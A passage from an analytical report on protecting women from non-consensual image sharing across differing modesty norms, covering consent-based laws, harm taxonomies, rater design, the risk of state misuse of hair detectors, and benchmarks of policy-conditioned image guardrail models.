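Meta's rule and Australia's attire clause protect different women. The woman in the video had chosen to appear in public without a hijab, so the attire clause would not cover her. Meta's rule could have covered her before her arrest, because it depends on danger rather than on how she usually dresses. It could also cover the less conservative woman in Chayn's study whose friends thought she deserved what happened. But someone at Meta has to estimate the danger, often in a country they know only through advisers.

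### Consent instead of content

Current offences have two main parts. The picture must be intimate, and the person shown must not have agreed to its being shared:

offence = intimate image AND no consent.

Australia defines an intimate image more broadly. Blum-Dumontet and Chayn would drop the requirement of intimacy, so that sharing any identifiable picture of a person without consent could count as abuse. Muslim Women's Network UK had made a similar argument in 2021 but kept the requirement. It wrote that people should get used to asking before they share, since "it is not that difficult to check first".

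The table applies the four approaches to pictures shared without the woman's permission, assuming that Australian law would otherwise apply and that Meta's new wording is taken literally.

| Picture | Australia | England and Wales | Meta's outing rule | Consent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin at the wedding party, posted publicly with her name | covered | not covered | covered if it endangers her | covered |
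| The same picture, posted in a group of relatives | covered | not covered | doubtful, since they know her | covered |
| Woman standing next to a boy | not covered | not covered | not covered if she is veiled | covered |
| Arrested woman in the Iranian video | not covered | not covered | not covered | covered, unless news is exempt |

Consent is the only test that covers the woman next to the boy. It also means lawmakers don't have to list every community's norms. In a British example from Blum-Dumontet that has nothing to do with modesty norms, a stalker posted a woman's ordinary selfies on pornographic websites, and men commented on them.

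Blum-Dumontet's main model is French law. Anyone sharing a picture taken in a private place needs written consent from every identifiable person in it. The French authorities interpret "private place" broadly, to include family gatherings and even sporting events. A picture taken in a public place requires consent only if it singles out an identifiable person. Consent for one use doesn't extend to another, so a woman who agrees to have a picture shared with her sisters has not agreed to have it shared with her brother's office. Offenders face up to a year in prison and a fine of 45,000 euros, or two years and 60,000 euros if they are the victim's current or former partner.

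French criminal law is narrower than this summary suggests. The main offence concerns deliberate intrusion into private life, and the law presumes consent if the person could see that someone was taking the picture and did not object. In 2016 France's highest court ruled that the offence did not cover a man who had shared a nude picture of his former partner, because she had agreed to let him take it. Parliament made such sharing a crime later that year, but only for sexual images. The cousin, who let a guest photograph her at the party, might therefore have to rely on a civil claim.

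Denmark has instead chosen to amend its copyright law to give people rights over AI-generated imitations of their appearance and voice, though the amendment was not yet in force in July 2026. Such a law could help a woman if someone used an image editor to remove her hijab in a photograph. It would not help with real photographs, which most of the women in Chayn's study feared. Critics in the EU also object that copyright traditionally belongs to the person who creates a work, not to the person it shows.

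The most serious objection to a consent rule is that people could use it to suppress pictures others ought to see. A police officer filmed beating a protester would not consent, nor would a politician photographed taking a bribe. France therefore exempts news events, public demonstrations, officials doing their jobs and images of historical value. Denmark's amendment exempts satire and social criticism, unless they contain misinformation that could seriously harm someone.

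These exemptions would probably protect most professional journalism. They offer less certainty to ordinary users, who would have to judge whether a street quarrel is a news event before posting it. The Law Commission worried that the word "intimate" was vague, but here the exemptions are vague instead. Platform moderators would have to make the same judgement when people with much to hide complain. Members of the public told the Oversight Board that the Iranian authorities already use mass reporting to get protest content removed from Instagram. Requiring the consent of everyone shown would give the authorities another ground for complaint.

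A consent rule would also cover much harmless behaviour. Under the French guidance, someone who photographs friends at a football match needs written permission from every identifiable person in the picture before sharing it. Few people probably ask. When nearly everyone breaks a rule, the police and platforms have to choose which violations to act on, and they might well choose those involving nudity. This is hard to check because, as Blum-Dumontet notes, France doesn't publish exact conviction figures.

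These objections are strongest against prison sentences. Under Australia's scheme, a regulator can order a picture's removal even when the person who posted it was not to blame. If a consent rule were limited to removal, honest mistakes would have milder consequences, though the rule would still need exemptions for news and protest.

Blum-Dumontet hopes that laws based on consent will lead companies to adopt the same test worldwide. Meta withdrew an Instagram feature that generated images of users without their consent, but it did so after a public backlash. The restrictions on Grok are less encouraging because, by Blum-Dumontet's account, X blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing only in places where it was illegal.

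## What a taxonomy for several norms would have to record

Most harm taxonomies, the lists of harm categories that safety systems recognise, define their categories by what an image shows, because most classifiers receive only the image. A taxonomy for several modesty norms would also have to record which facts an image can't show and who supplies them. For example, a consent rule depends on whether the woman in a picture agreed to its being shared. A court can ask her, but a classifier has to score the picture without her answer.

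### What the best image-only classifier could estimate

Jang and colleagues treat harm as a property of an image and a culture together. This is an improvement on judging the image alone, but it still can't explain the cousin's picture from the wedding party in Riyadh. The image and the culture are the same on her sisters' phones and in her brother's office, yet only the copy in the office does harm. Write the harm as

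H(I, n, a, c),

where I is the image, n is the norms of the person shown (including what she normally wears in public), a is the audience, and c is whether she agreed to that audience. A classifier that receives only I can't compute H. At best it can estimate the average of H over all the situations in which such a picture turns up:

E[H | I].

More training data can't take it any further. If the classifier gives the image a score s, its expected squared error is

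E[(H − s)² | I] = Var(H | I) + (s − E[H | I])².

Training can shrink the last term to zero by bringing the score to the average. The variance term comes from facts that aren't in the image, so improving the model doesn't reduce it. If half the copies of a picture are harmful (H = 1) and half are harmless (H = 0), a perfect image-only classifier gives every copy 0.5, and a moderator can't use that score to tell which copies are harmful.

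For most pictures of uncovered hair, the average is probably very low. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 200 photographs of bareheaded women shows someone who veils in public and did not agree to have the photograph shared. Then 50 of every 10,000 such photographs are harmful. The table uses invented numbers to compare three ways to look for those 50.

| Rule | Harmful pictures caught | Other pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right |
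|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every bareheaded woman | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| Flag only pictures that look like a women-only party | 30 | 299 | 9% |
| Act on a report from the person shown | 20 | 10 | 67% |

The party rule's assumptions are that 60% of the harmful pictures and 3% of the others look like women-only parties. Such visual clues help, but nine in ten of the rule's flags are still wrong. The report rule's assumptions are that 40% of the women affected file a report and that one in a thousand of the other pictures gets a false or mistaken report. This rule catches fewer pictures than either of the others, but most of its flags are right because the woman knows what the image can't show.

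Doctors accept many false alarms when they screen for a rare and dangerous disease. By that reasoning, flagging every picture of a bareheaded woman is worthwhile if a missed picture does more than 199 times as much damage as a wrong flag (9,950 / 50). The damage from a picture that leads to a killing easily exceeds that ratio. But this holds only if the flag prevents the harm, and a relative can click through a blur. Removing the pictures might prevent more harm, but it would also delete 9,950 that their subjects had no objection to. Doctors also follow a positive result with a better test. The equivalent here would be to ask the woman, but a platform often can't reach her because someone else posted the picture.

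### Description first, judgement second

A label such as "suggestive" combines what is in a picture with what somebody thinks of it. A scheme for several norms would keep these apart. Labellers would first write a description D(I) of what anyone can see, namely visible body parts, garments, physical contact, setting and signs of editing. Each norm n would then be a written rule J that turns the description, the audience and the consent into a judgement:

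judgement = Jₙ(D(I), a, c).

Hive's coloured drawing of the body is a simple rule of this type. It contains a single norm and does not record the audience or consent.

Keeping descriptions separate from norms makes adding a new norm less work. Suppose five raters have judged each of 100,000 images by one definition. Judging the images the same way by another community's definition would take 500,000 new judgements. If the images already have descriptions, someone in that community can write a rule that uses them, and raters can check a sample of the results.

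Labellers should record whether a person is wearing a headscarf without inferring the person's religion. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) examine systems that tag images. They discuss tags for properties that nobody can determine from appearance, such as character traits, emotions and gender. They also warn that sorting people into groups by how they look makes the groups seem more fixed than they are and can deny people the chance to say who they are. The tag "Muslim woman, unveiled" would do both. "Hair visible, no headscarf" makes no claim about the woman's beliefs, and another labeller can check it.

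Gender is harder to leave out, because most modesty rules treat women and men differently. A labeller could record the person's apparent gender, mark it as a guess, and let the person's own account replace it. This would not have helped the transgender woman in Chayn's study whose harassers used a picture from before her transition. To anyone who doesn't know her, that picture may look like an ordinary portrait of a man.

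A list of things to describe isn't neutral either. Katzman and colleagues point out that tags express what and who is important in an image. Hive's labellers never recorded hair because nobody had put it on the list. A new scheme would have gaps too, so labellers need a free-text field and communities need a way to propose additions. A field for "symbols added to the picture", for example, would have captured the heart emojis in the Pakistani collages.

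### One photograph under three norms

A record for the wedding picture might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts visible | face, hair, neck, arms | labeller |
| Garments | sleeveless dress, no headscarf | labeller |
| Physical contact | none | labeller |
| Setting | indoor party, only women in view | labeller |
| Signs of editing | none noticed | labeller |
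| Usual dress in public | headscarf and abaya | the cousin |
| Audience she agreed to | her sisters | the cousin |
| Actual audience | differs from copy to copy | the cousin, or whoever reports the copy |

The next table applies three norms to the record. The nudity norm forbids only bare genitals, buttocks or female breasts. The newspaper's rule, taken from a Haredi weekly, is to print no pictures of women. The family's rule is a simplified version of what people in the Gulf told Abokhodair and Vieweg. Under it, men who are not close relatives may not see a woman's hair or arms, and nobody may pass on her picture without her permission.

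| What happens to the picture | Nudity norm | Newspaper's rule | Family's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cousin sends it to her sisters | acceptable | not for print | acceptable |
| A guest sends it to a female neighbour without asking | acceptable | not for print | objectionable |
| A stranger sends it to her brother's office | acceptable | not for print | objectionable |
| A copy turns up with no information about it | acceptable | not for print | cannot tell |

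An ordinary classifier could learn the nudity norm and the newspaper's rule from labelled images, because their results don't change from row to row, but it could not learn the family's rule from any number of them.

"Cannot tell" needs to be a separate answer. If a database allows only "safe" and "unsafe", somebody will enter the unexplained copy as safe, and every later test will count passing it as a success. Jang and colleagues' records include a flag for disputed readings, but it is empty in every record because they left disputed items out of the benchmark. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but a company that did the same would discard many of the pictures its moderators most need guidance on.

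### How police could use a detector of uncovered hair

Anyone who adds "hair visible, no headscarf" to a list of labels has to consider who else might want to use it. Iranian law requires women to wear the hijab in public, and the state already gathers images and reports to enforce this. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* on Iran (2025) describes court cases from the second half of 2024 in which the evidence included "pictures submitted by the police". Courts fined most of the women and sentenced some to flogging. In April 2024 the authorities used drones to check women's dress in Tehran and southern Iran. New facial recognition software at the gate of a Tehran university reportedly monitors its women students.

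The mission also obtained a copy of Nazer, a mobile app that lets the police and vetted members of the public report women in vehicles. The user enters the place, the time and the number plate. The system then alerts the police and texts the car's owner a warning that the car will be impounded if they ignore the message. A September 2024 update extended the app to taxis, public transport and ambulances.

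The evidence about Nazer is strong because the mission examined the app itself. The evidence about the facial recognition software is less certain, and Iran has never let the mission into the country. Nothing in the report shows that the police use a classifier to recognise uncovered hair. Nazer relies on people to spot it. A hair detector could do this instead, and face recognition could then identify the person.

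Such a detector would suit the police far better than the women it was meant to protect. In the invented example, flagging every bareheaded woman was right 0.5% of the time, because protecting women depends on their habits and consent. A police force that treats every bareheaded woman in public as an offender doesn't need to know either, so it would count nearly every correct detection in a street photograph as a success.

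Iranian enforcement has also moved further into social media. In August 2026, Tehran's prosecutor announced an office for "moral security" with 12 judges, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court*. The office's remit includes hijab violations, and its monitoring unit continuously reviews online content. Dadbaan, an Iranian legal network, objected that a choice of clothing can't justify detention or a blocked account without an explicit law.

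A finished detector, with labelled examples and a category for missing headscarves, would save Iran's engineers work. Withholding it would not stop a determined state, because photo-editing programs already pick out hair so that people can recolour it, and those engineers could adapt such a tool. Still, the danger is severe enough to justify caution. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) found that Iran's violations against women, including hijab enforcement, cumulatively amount to gender persecution.

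A taxonomy can include uncovered hair without anyone deploying a detector for it. Researchers need the label for test pictures of women who have agreed to take part. A platform that acts on reports doesn't need to search other pictures for hair. An image editor built not to uncover hair that was covered in the original photograph needs to locate hair, but it can compare the two images and then delete the result of the comparison. None of these uses requires a stored list of bareheaded women, and nobody should link the labels to names or face data.

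### Letting the person shown decide

Leaving the decision to the person shown avoids much of this danger. It also respects women who reject their community's norm. In November 2024 the Iranian authorities arrested Roshnak Alishah over a video she had posted of herself, without a hijab, confronting a motorcyclist who had assaulted her. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reports that she received 14 lashes. A filter that followed the official norm would have hidden the video, but one that followed her own decision would have left it up.

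A woman's decision about her own picture can't settle everything, though. She can't report a picture she doesn't know about, and her relatives may see it before she learns of it. Two people in the same photograph may want different things. Viewers who don't want to see bare arms also have an interest, which they can protect with a filter on their own screens.

Other people can also force the woman pictured to make a statement. The Jerusalem Post reports that several Iranian social media users were made to publish apology videos on their own accounts. A father or husband could dictate a removal request or its withdrawal. The record therefore needs a separate entry for each person in the picture, with the date of each statement and how it was verified. Even then, verifying that a request came from her doesn't establish that she made it freely.

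Giving her the decision also favours one norm over others. In families that regard honour as shared, a brother may believe he has a say in whether his sister's picture circulates, since he will be ridiculed, but this rule gives him none. Giving relatives a say would let them remove pictures that a woman wants to publish, which is how many of the families in Chayn's study controlled women. The rule seems right for that reason, but nobody should present it as neutral.

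### Choosing whose norms to write down

An "Iranian norm" based on the law would differ from one based on what people wear in Tehran. AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026) describes women without headscarves, some in crop tops, at outdoor cafes. It reports that hard-liners want a clampdown, while top leaders fear a backlash. Support for the government doesn't predict dress well either. CNN's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026) reports that women without headscarves often appeared at pro-government events at the height of that year's conflict with the United States.

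Enforcement and dress in Iran also change quickly and vary by place. Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* reports that the patrols have largely vanished and uncovered hair is commonplace, though the law remains and the change is uneven. But in August 2026, BBC Persian reported a renewed presence of the morality police. A rule copied from the statute would miss this variation, and one based on a single summer in Tehran might be out of date within months.

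Naming a norm after its content would be more accurate than naming it after a country or religion. "Hair is private before unrelated men" is a rule that some Iranians, Saudis and British Pakistanis hold and others reject. Each entry should have a date, its sources and an estimate of how many people in a stated group accept it. In their own data, Jang and colleagues call an item harmful in a region when documented sources and local reviewers support that label, and they caution that it doesn't mean the whole culture agrees.

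It also matters who speaks for a group. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026), a paper that applies social theory to the design of AI systems, argues that researchers working on how to serve plural values have given too little attention to how people organise and contest those values. It adds that a system should not enact every preference people express. A company that asks "the community" about modesty could easily end up asking clerics and fathers. The women whose pictures are affected should write and test the rules meant to protect them, and if some women reject a rule, the taxonomy should record their objections beside it.

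### What to ask raters, and how to keep their answers

Describing and judging call for different questions. To describe a picture, raters answer questions with checkable answers, such as whether the hair is visible. To judge it, they should answer for a stated situation. DIVE, the dataset that Rastogi and colleagues built, asked only about harm to viewers. A study of modesty would need more:

- Who, if anyone, should not see this picture?
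- If they saw it, how much harm would it do to the person shown, and to her relatives?
- Would your answer change if she had agreed?
- Does it bother you to see it yourself?
- What would most people around you say?

The last question separates personal views from expected reactions. The Qatari or Saudi man whose sisters hid their phones from him would have answered it differently from the others, because he did not mind but expected everyone else would.

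Researchers could show raters the same picture with captions that differ only in the audience and the consent. Suppose the raters score the harm to the woman from 0 to 4, with these invented averages.

| | She agreed | She did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Her sisters see it | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Unrelated men see it | 1.3 | 3.6 |

The overall average is 1.4, which suggests mild harm and fits perhaps only the situation in which unrelated men see the picture with her agreement. A single label per image is clearly inadequate if scores vary this much across captions for many pictures, but it is enough if they hardly vary. No study of modesty norms seems to have tested this yet.

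DIVE's form has two features worth copying. Raters could answer "unsure", for instance if they did not understand a cultural reference, and they saw only the text prompt until they chose to view the image. For modesty research, the images would have to show either invented people or women who had agreed to let strangers rate them.

Sampling needs equal care. DIVE's equal-sized groups make its estimates for minorities as precise as those for everyone else, and its results show that combinations of traits matter. The ratio of agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders, which Davani and colleagues also used, was 1.04 for the youngest raters and 1.12 for Black raters, but 1.39 for young Black raters. "Muslim women" may be just as broad a category, because it combines women who veil before all unrelated men with women who never veil. A modesty study should recruit by practice, such as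 whether a woman covers and before whom, as well as by age and whether she lives in a city or a village. Rastogi and colleagues suggest looking beyond demographics to people's values.

The number of raters limits what anyone can conclude about a single picture. DIVE collected about 32 answers per picture, or roughly six from each ethnic group. If half of a group objects to a picture, the 95% margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 25 raters and 10 points with 100. Six raters are far too few to establish a group's view of one picture, though their answers are useful for averages over hundreds of pictures.

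The dataset should keep every answer, since a majority vote would discard the disagreement. An entry might read "women who veil before unrelated men: 14 object, 3 don't, 3 unsure". Neutral answers should be kept too. In *LIVS* (2025), which collected local groups' preferences between images of public spaces, about half of the comparisons stayed neutral. *LIVS* interprets this as a sign of persistent tensions that no single, fixed model could resolve. Some raters may just have seen little difference between the images, so it is worth asking why they chose the neutral option.

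### Results for each group

With these records, engineers can calculate a classifier's recall separately for each group g, using that group's own labels. They can do the same for the false positive rate, the share of acceptable pictures that the classifier flags:

false positive rate for g = FP_g / (FP_g + TN_g)

TN_g (true negatives) is the number of pictures that the group finds acceptable and the classifier does not flag. Suppose a classifier flags 110 of 1,000 pictures, and three groups judge the same 1,000. The relaxed group objects to 60, the middle group to those 60 and 40 more, and the strict group to those 100 and another 200.

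| Group | Pictures it objects to | Caught | Recall | Acceptable pictures flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 60 | 58 | 97% | 52 of 940 | 5.5% |
| Middle | 100 | 90 | 90% | 20 of 900 | 2.2% |
| Strict | 300 | 105 | 35% | 5 of 700 | 0.7% |

If 30% of users are in the relaxed group, 60% in the middle group and 10% in the strict group, average recall is about 86%. A company could truthfully publish that figure even though the classifier missed almost two thirds of what the strict group objects to.

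Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, recommend benchmarks that measure each objective separately. They call a new model a Pareto improvement if it does at least as well as the old one on every objective and better on at least one. Flagging five more of the 40 pictures that only the relaxed group accepts would not qualify, because it would add five false positives for that group. Flagging the two missed pictures that the relaxed group objects to would qualify, because the other two groups object to them too.

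A single shared filter will inevitably make some errors, because the three groups disagree about 240 pictures and at least one group will count any decision on each of these as a mistake. Better engineering can fix errors on the pictures that all three groups judge alike. For the 240, a company has to choose whose errors to accept or let the groups use different settings. Averaging the groups' judgments makes that choice implicitly, by weighting each group according to its size.

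Members of a group also disagree with each other, so "the strict group's label" depends on how many of them must object before a picture counts as explicit. Engineers could report recall for pictures that at least 20%, 50% and 80% of the group object to. Rastogi and colleagues did something similar when they recalculated the miss rates of existing safety filters at several levels of rated harm. If recall is 35% at one cutoff and 80% at another, the report should include both.

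A classifier can also reach the right answer by using the wrong rule. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares AI models with how particular organisations make decisions, found that models could reach similar accuracy in one domain while differing greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's process. A filter that passes the wedding picture on the sisters' phones may have applied the family's rule, or it may have ignored hair. Testing the same picture with the brother's office as the audience would show which.

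### Which kind of pluralism fits which task

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways an AI system can be pluralistic, or able to represent diverse values. An Overton-pluralistic model gives the full range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully answers from whichever perspective someone specifies. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would, so if 20% of that population objects to the wedding picture, the model calls it objectionable 20% of the time.

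| Task | Best fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a woman who wonders whether to post a picture | range of reasonable answers | she can weigh the reactions herself |
| Explain a reported picture to a moderator | range of reasonable answers | the moderator may not know the norm |
| Run a viewer's own filter | steerable | the viewer has chosen a rule |
| Predict how a community would react to a set of pictures | matching a population | the shares are what the researcher wants to know |
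| Decide on a removal request | none of the three | it depends on the facts and on her consent |

A filter can't give a range of answers, because it must either show a picture or hide it. Matching a population would be worse, because the filter would hide the wedding picture from one viewer in five at random, whatever each of them wanted. Sorensen and colleagues note that randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. The remaining option for filters is steerability, with the audience and consent supplied from outside.

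Each way of representing several norms needs a decision that the technique can't supply. If a model presents a range of reasonable answers, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, because presenting a fringe view as one of two equal sides creates false balance. If a model matches the opinions of a population, somebody has to choose the population, and the model then repeats common opinions more often even when they are harmful. If users can steer a model toward a perspective, somebody has to decide which perspectives are acceptable. For example, a viewer's wish to avoid bare arms seems harmless, but a request to list every unveiled woman in a city is not, even if both cite the same rule about dress.

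Steering by group name also risks what Sorensen and colleagues call "flattening", or reducing varied people to a stereotype. It may not work well either. Rastogi and colleagues prompted one of Google's small Gemma models to rate DIVE's pictures as a member of a given demographic group would. Naming the group raised the correlation with that group's real ratings from about 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Adding examples made no consistent difference. Larger models may do better, but a model told to "rate this as a South Asian woman of 50" must still infer what she believes about hair, arms and unrelated men, which a written rule could state.

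## Whether one model can apply several written definitions

Some newer filters, called policy-conditioned guardrails, take a written policy together with an image and classify the image according to that policy. If this works, a company could serve a stricter community by editing the policy, without collecting new labels or training a new classifier.

### How a policy becomes an input

Most of these guardrails are vision-language models, which process text and images together. An encoder turns the image into embeddings, which the model processes in one sequence with those of the policy's words. It then generates an answer, typically whether the image breaks the policy and which rule it breaks, and sometimes why. The classifier's score C(I) becomes C(I, P), where P is the policy text. Nobody retrains the model when P changes, so any change in its answer comes from the new text.

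Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe one of the simplest designs. Their model receives a yes/no question and the content, and computes how strongly it favours "yes" and "no" as the next word. If these strengths are z_yes and z_no, the score is

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

and the model answers "yes" if s is above 0.5. Take the picture from the women-only wedding party in Riyadh. The question "Is anyone in this image naked?" might give strengths of −3 and 2, for a score of 0.01. "Does this image show a woman's hair?" might give 3 and −1, for a score of 0.98. (The strengths are invented.)

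The text can also include facts that the picture doesn't show. An operator could add that the cousin agreed to show the picture only to her sisters, and that this copy turned up at her brother's office. In principle, a guardrail could apply the family's rule and not just a rule about visible skin. But the published image tests vary only the policy and leave out the audience and consent.

### Five policies for the same images

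Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, built a test called SafeEditBench to find out whether models follow the policy they are given. They took unsafe images from an existing test set and used Google's image editor to make a nearly identical safe version of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five policies, from L1, the most permissive, to L5, the strictest. The share labelled unsafe rises from 0% under L1 to 59% under L5.

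L5's modesty rule requires women's clothing to cover the body "from the neck to the ankles" and men's to cover the torso and legs. The policy also forbids tight clothes, kisses and dances with swaying hips. The cousin's sleeveless dress would make the wedding picture unsafe, even on her sisters' phones. But L5 has no rule about hair, so a portrait of her in a loose, long-sleeved dress without her headscarf would pass.

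Gemini, Google's language model, generated all five policies, so neither the researchers nor a conservative community wrote L5. That policy belongs to an invented theocracy led by a High Theocrat, and it also bans gambling, lending at interest and public dissent. Piao and colleagues call L1 and L5 counterintuitive and say that L3 and L4 reflect widely accepted norms. That is a strange description of L4, which forbids questioning the legitimacy of the state. Some families would also find L5's ban on pictures of kissing quite ordinary rather than counterintuitive.

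In the table, the L1 column gives the percentage of images each model correctly passed, because no images were unsafe under L1. The other columns give F1 as a percentage, a score that accounts for both missed and wrongly flagged images.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 65 | 15 | 24 | 61 | 44 |
| GLM-4V-9B | 0 | 15 | 28 | 68 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47 | 21 | 37 | 71 | 70 |
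| QwenGuard-3B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 0 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 45 | 6 | 14 | 37 | 51 |
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | 11 | 10 | 28 | 49 | 50 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16 | 14 | 33 | 66 | 52 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49 | 17 | 32 | 66 | 65 |
| SafeGuard-VL, second stage only | 44 | 20 | 35 | 70 | 65 |
| The same, trained on edited pairs | 54 | 23 | 36 | 73 | 66 |

The first three are general-purpose models and the rest are safety models, with the researchers' own in the last two rows.

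Under L5, no model in the table scores a higher F1 than a filter that flags every image regardless of the policy. If a share p of the images is unsafe, that filter's F1 is 2p / (1 + p), which is 74% for p = 0.59. GLM-4V-9B comes closest, with 73%, but it also flagged every image under L1, so the policy probably had little effect on its answers. Llama Guard seems to have passed nearly everything. QwenGuard-3B's zeros under both L1 and L5 may mean that it often gave no usable answer.

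The test is also small. All the L1 scores are multiples of 1/118, which suggests the results rest on 118 images, though the paper mentions 128 images in one place and 62 pairs in another. The images came from a general collection covering nine kinds of harm. L5's score combines clothing with blasphemy, despair and politics, so it doesn't measure how well any model applies the rule about clothing.

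### Two stages of training

Piao and colleagues' model, SafeGuard-VL, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the first stage, it learns to describe harmful images without judging them. Before this training, its captions tend to leave out the harmful part, so a second, more permissive model adds the missing details and changes as little else as possible. SafeGuard-VL then trains on about 100,000 of these corrected captions.

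The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answer that earn rewards. The model is given an image and a policy, writes a judgement with reasons, and gets a reward if its verdict matches the label for that policy. The hope is that this teaches the model to consult the policy instead of only learning the answers, as it would if trained to copy them.

After being trained to copy labelled answers for L1 alone, the model called every image safe, whatever policy it received. The same training on L5 alone raised its L5 score to 84%, well above the score for flagging everything, but the model then wrongly flagged 59% of the images under L1. So a model can learn a strict policy fairly well from labelled examples and still keep applying it when given a different one.

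The evidence for the two-stage method is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Piao and colleagues don't report how the full two-stage model did on SafeEditBench. The version with only the second stage scored 45.6% overall, below the 48.7% of the general-purpose model it started from. Adding edited pairs to its training raised its score to 49.4%, less than one point above the general-purpose model on a test of about 118 images. The full model got an F1 of 89% on sexual content in UnsafeBench, but that benchmark applies only OpenAI's definition.

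### Scoring whether the answer changes

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test, PolicyShiftBench, on which a filter can't score well by flagging everything. The test has 2,000 cases made from 265 images and 28 policies. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows swimwear, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Fixed rules then turned those facts into a label for each policy. A scheme for several norms would need to separate description from judgement in this way.

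The new score, called the flip score, uses pairs of cases with the same image but different correct answers. A bikini picture, for instance, is allowed under the general social-media policy and forbidden under the family one. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. The table gives some of the results in percent.

| Model | F1 | Flip score |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything (calculated) | 67 | 0 |
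| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59 | 3 |
| SafeGuard-VL, second stage only | 51 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 71 | 51 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 77 | 72 |

Most specialised safety models hardly ever changed their answer correctly. The general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google did so about half the time, and their successors may do better. Song and colleagues' own model, PolicyShiftGuard, did best. It also scored 61.7% on SafeEditBench, well ahead of SafeGuard-VL.

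PolicyShiftGuard owes much of this to training on matched pairs. For each pair, let s₊ be the model's "unsafe" score under the policy that forbids the image and s₋ its score under the policy that allows it. Part of the penalty during training is

max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋)),

which disappears only when the first score exceeds the second by at least the margin m. The picture is the same both times, so the model can't reduce this penalty by looking harder at the picture. Without this term, F1 fell from 77% to 59%.

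The model outputs only "false", or "true" with the number of the category. Versions that wrote out their reasoning first were slower and scored about 12 points lower on F1. This makes it harder for users to appeal, because the best-performing version identifies the category a picture broke but gives no explanation.

PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy fell from 86% on the kinds of policy it had trained on to 70% on policies held back for the test. On the held-back policies, guessing would get 50% and people got 90%. Only one held-back policy concerned nudity, and it was for medical images.

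None of the 28 policies contains a rule about veils or covered arms. The strictest nudity policy, labelled "Strict Puritan / Family Safe", goes no further than restricting swimwear and deep kissing. A separate policy for "the Middle East or strict religious dietary communities" forbids pork and alcohol but explicitly allows offensive gestures. All the nudity policies would allow the wedding picture. Adding a dress rule would require new labels as well as new policy text, because the recorded facts don't include hair, sleeves or headscarves.

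### Written rules on real posts

Tests built from policies can exaggerate how useful a model would be on a platform, where most posts are harmless. Majumdar and colleagues tested general-purpose models on ModerationBench, a set of 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and often images. A quarter were random posts, a quarter had labels from Bluesky, a quarter were unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones, and a quarter came from verified organisations and were presumably safe. Two of the researchers judged each post by Bluesky's labels, and a third settled disagreements.

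On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. The published figures fit a sample with 24 unsafe posts. Gemini caught 16 of them, missed 8 and wrongly flagged 13 others, so

F1 = (2 × 16) / (2 × 16 + 13 + 8) = 32 / 53 = 0.60.

Bluesky's system caught 3 and had no false positives. The difference is large, but it depends on very few posts, and the labels include threats and rudeness as well as nudity. Bluesky leaves some of those labels to human moderators.

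When the models had only Bluesky's short label descriptions, they flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules, including Hive's, roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. A stricter community would probably also need to write down its exceptions. A policy that said only "no immodest pictures" would leave the threshold for immodesty up to the model.

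Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the rules with examples of past decisions. Gemini did about as well this way, at 0.59, but cost nearly three times as much to run. Examples might help teach a norm that people find hard to put into words, but for modesty the most useful examples would be the private pictures themselves, which the operator would have to send to the model with every query.

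A written policy still leaves room for interpretation. When two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different rules from the same policy. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision, and their agreement score was only 0.27, closer to chance than to perfect agreement.

### Open guard models that accept images

Some of the guard models that a company can download to run its own filter respond only weakly to new instructions. Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts when it used its own list of harms. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised this only to 0.24, while the general-purpose model it was built from got 0.44 with the same policy. Safety training apparently fixed one definition so firmly that a different written policy could change the model's classifications only a little.

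Shieldstral is designed to follow new instructions, but it flagged 34% of the random posts. It caught nearly all the unsafe ones, yet its F1 was 0.13 because most of its flags were wrong. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since Shieldstral was trained on short questions but was given a whole policy here.

The table shows what some open guard models accept, mostly according to Calvi and colleagues. It also includes the model family from *SingGuard* (2026), which lets operators extend its default rules when they use it.

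| Model | Accepts images | Designed for changing policies |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | no | yes |
| ShieldGemma 2 | yes, images only | yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | yes | no |
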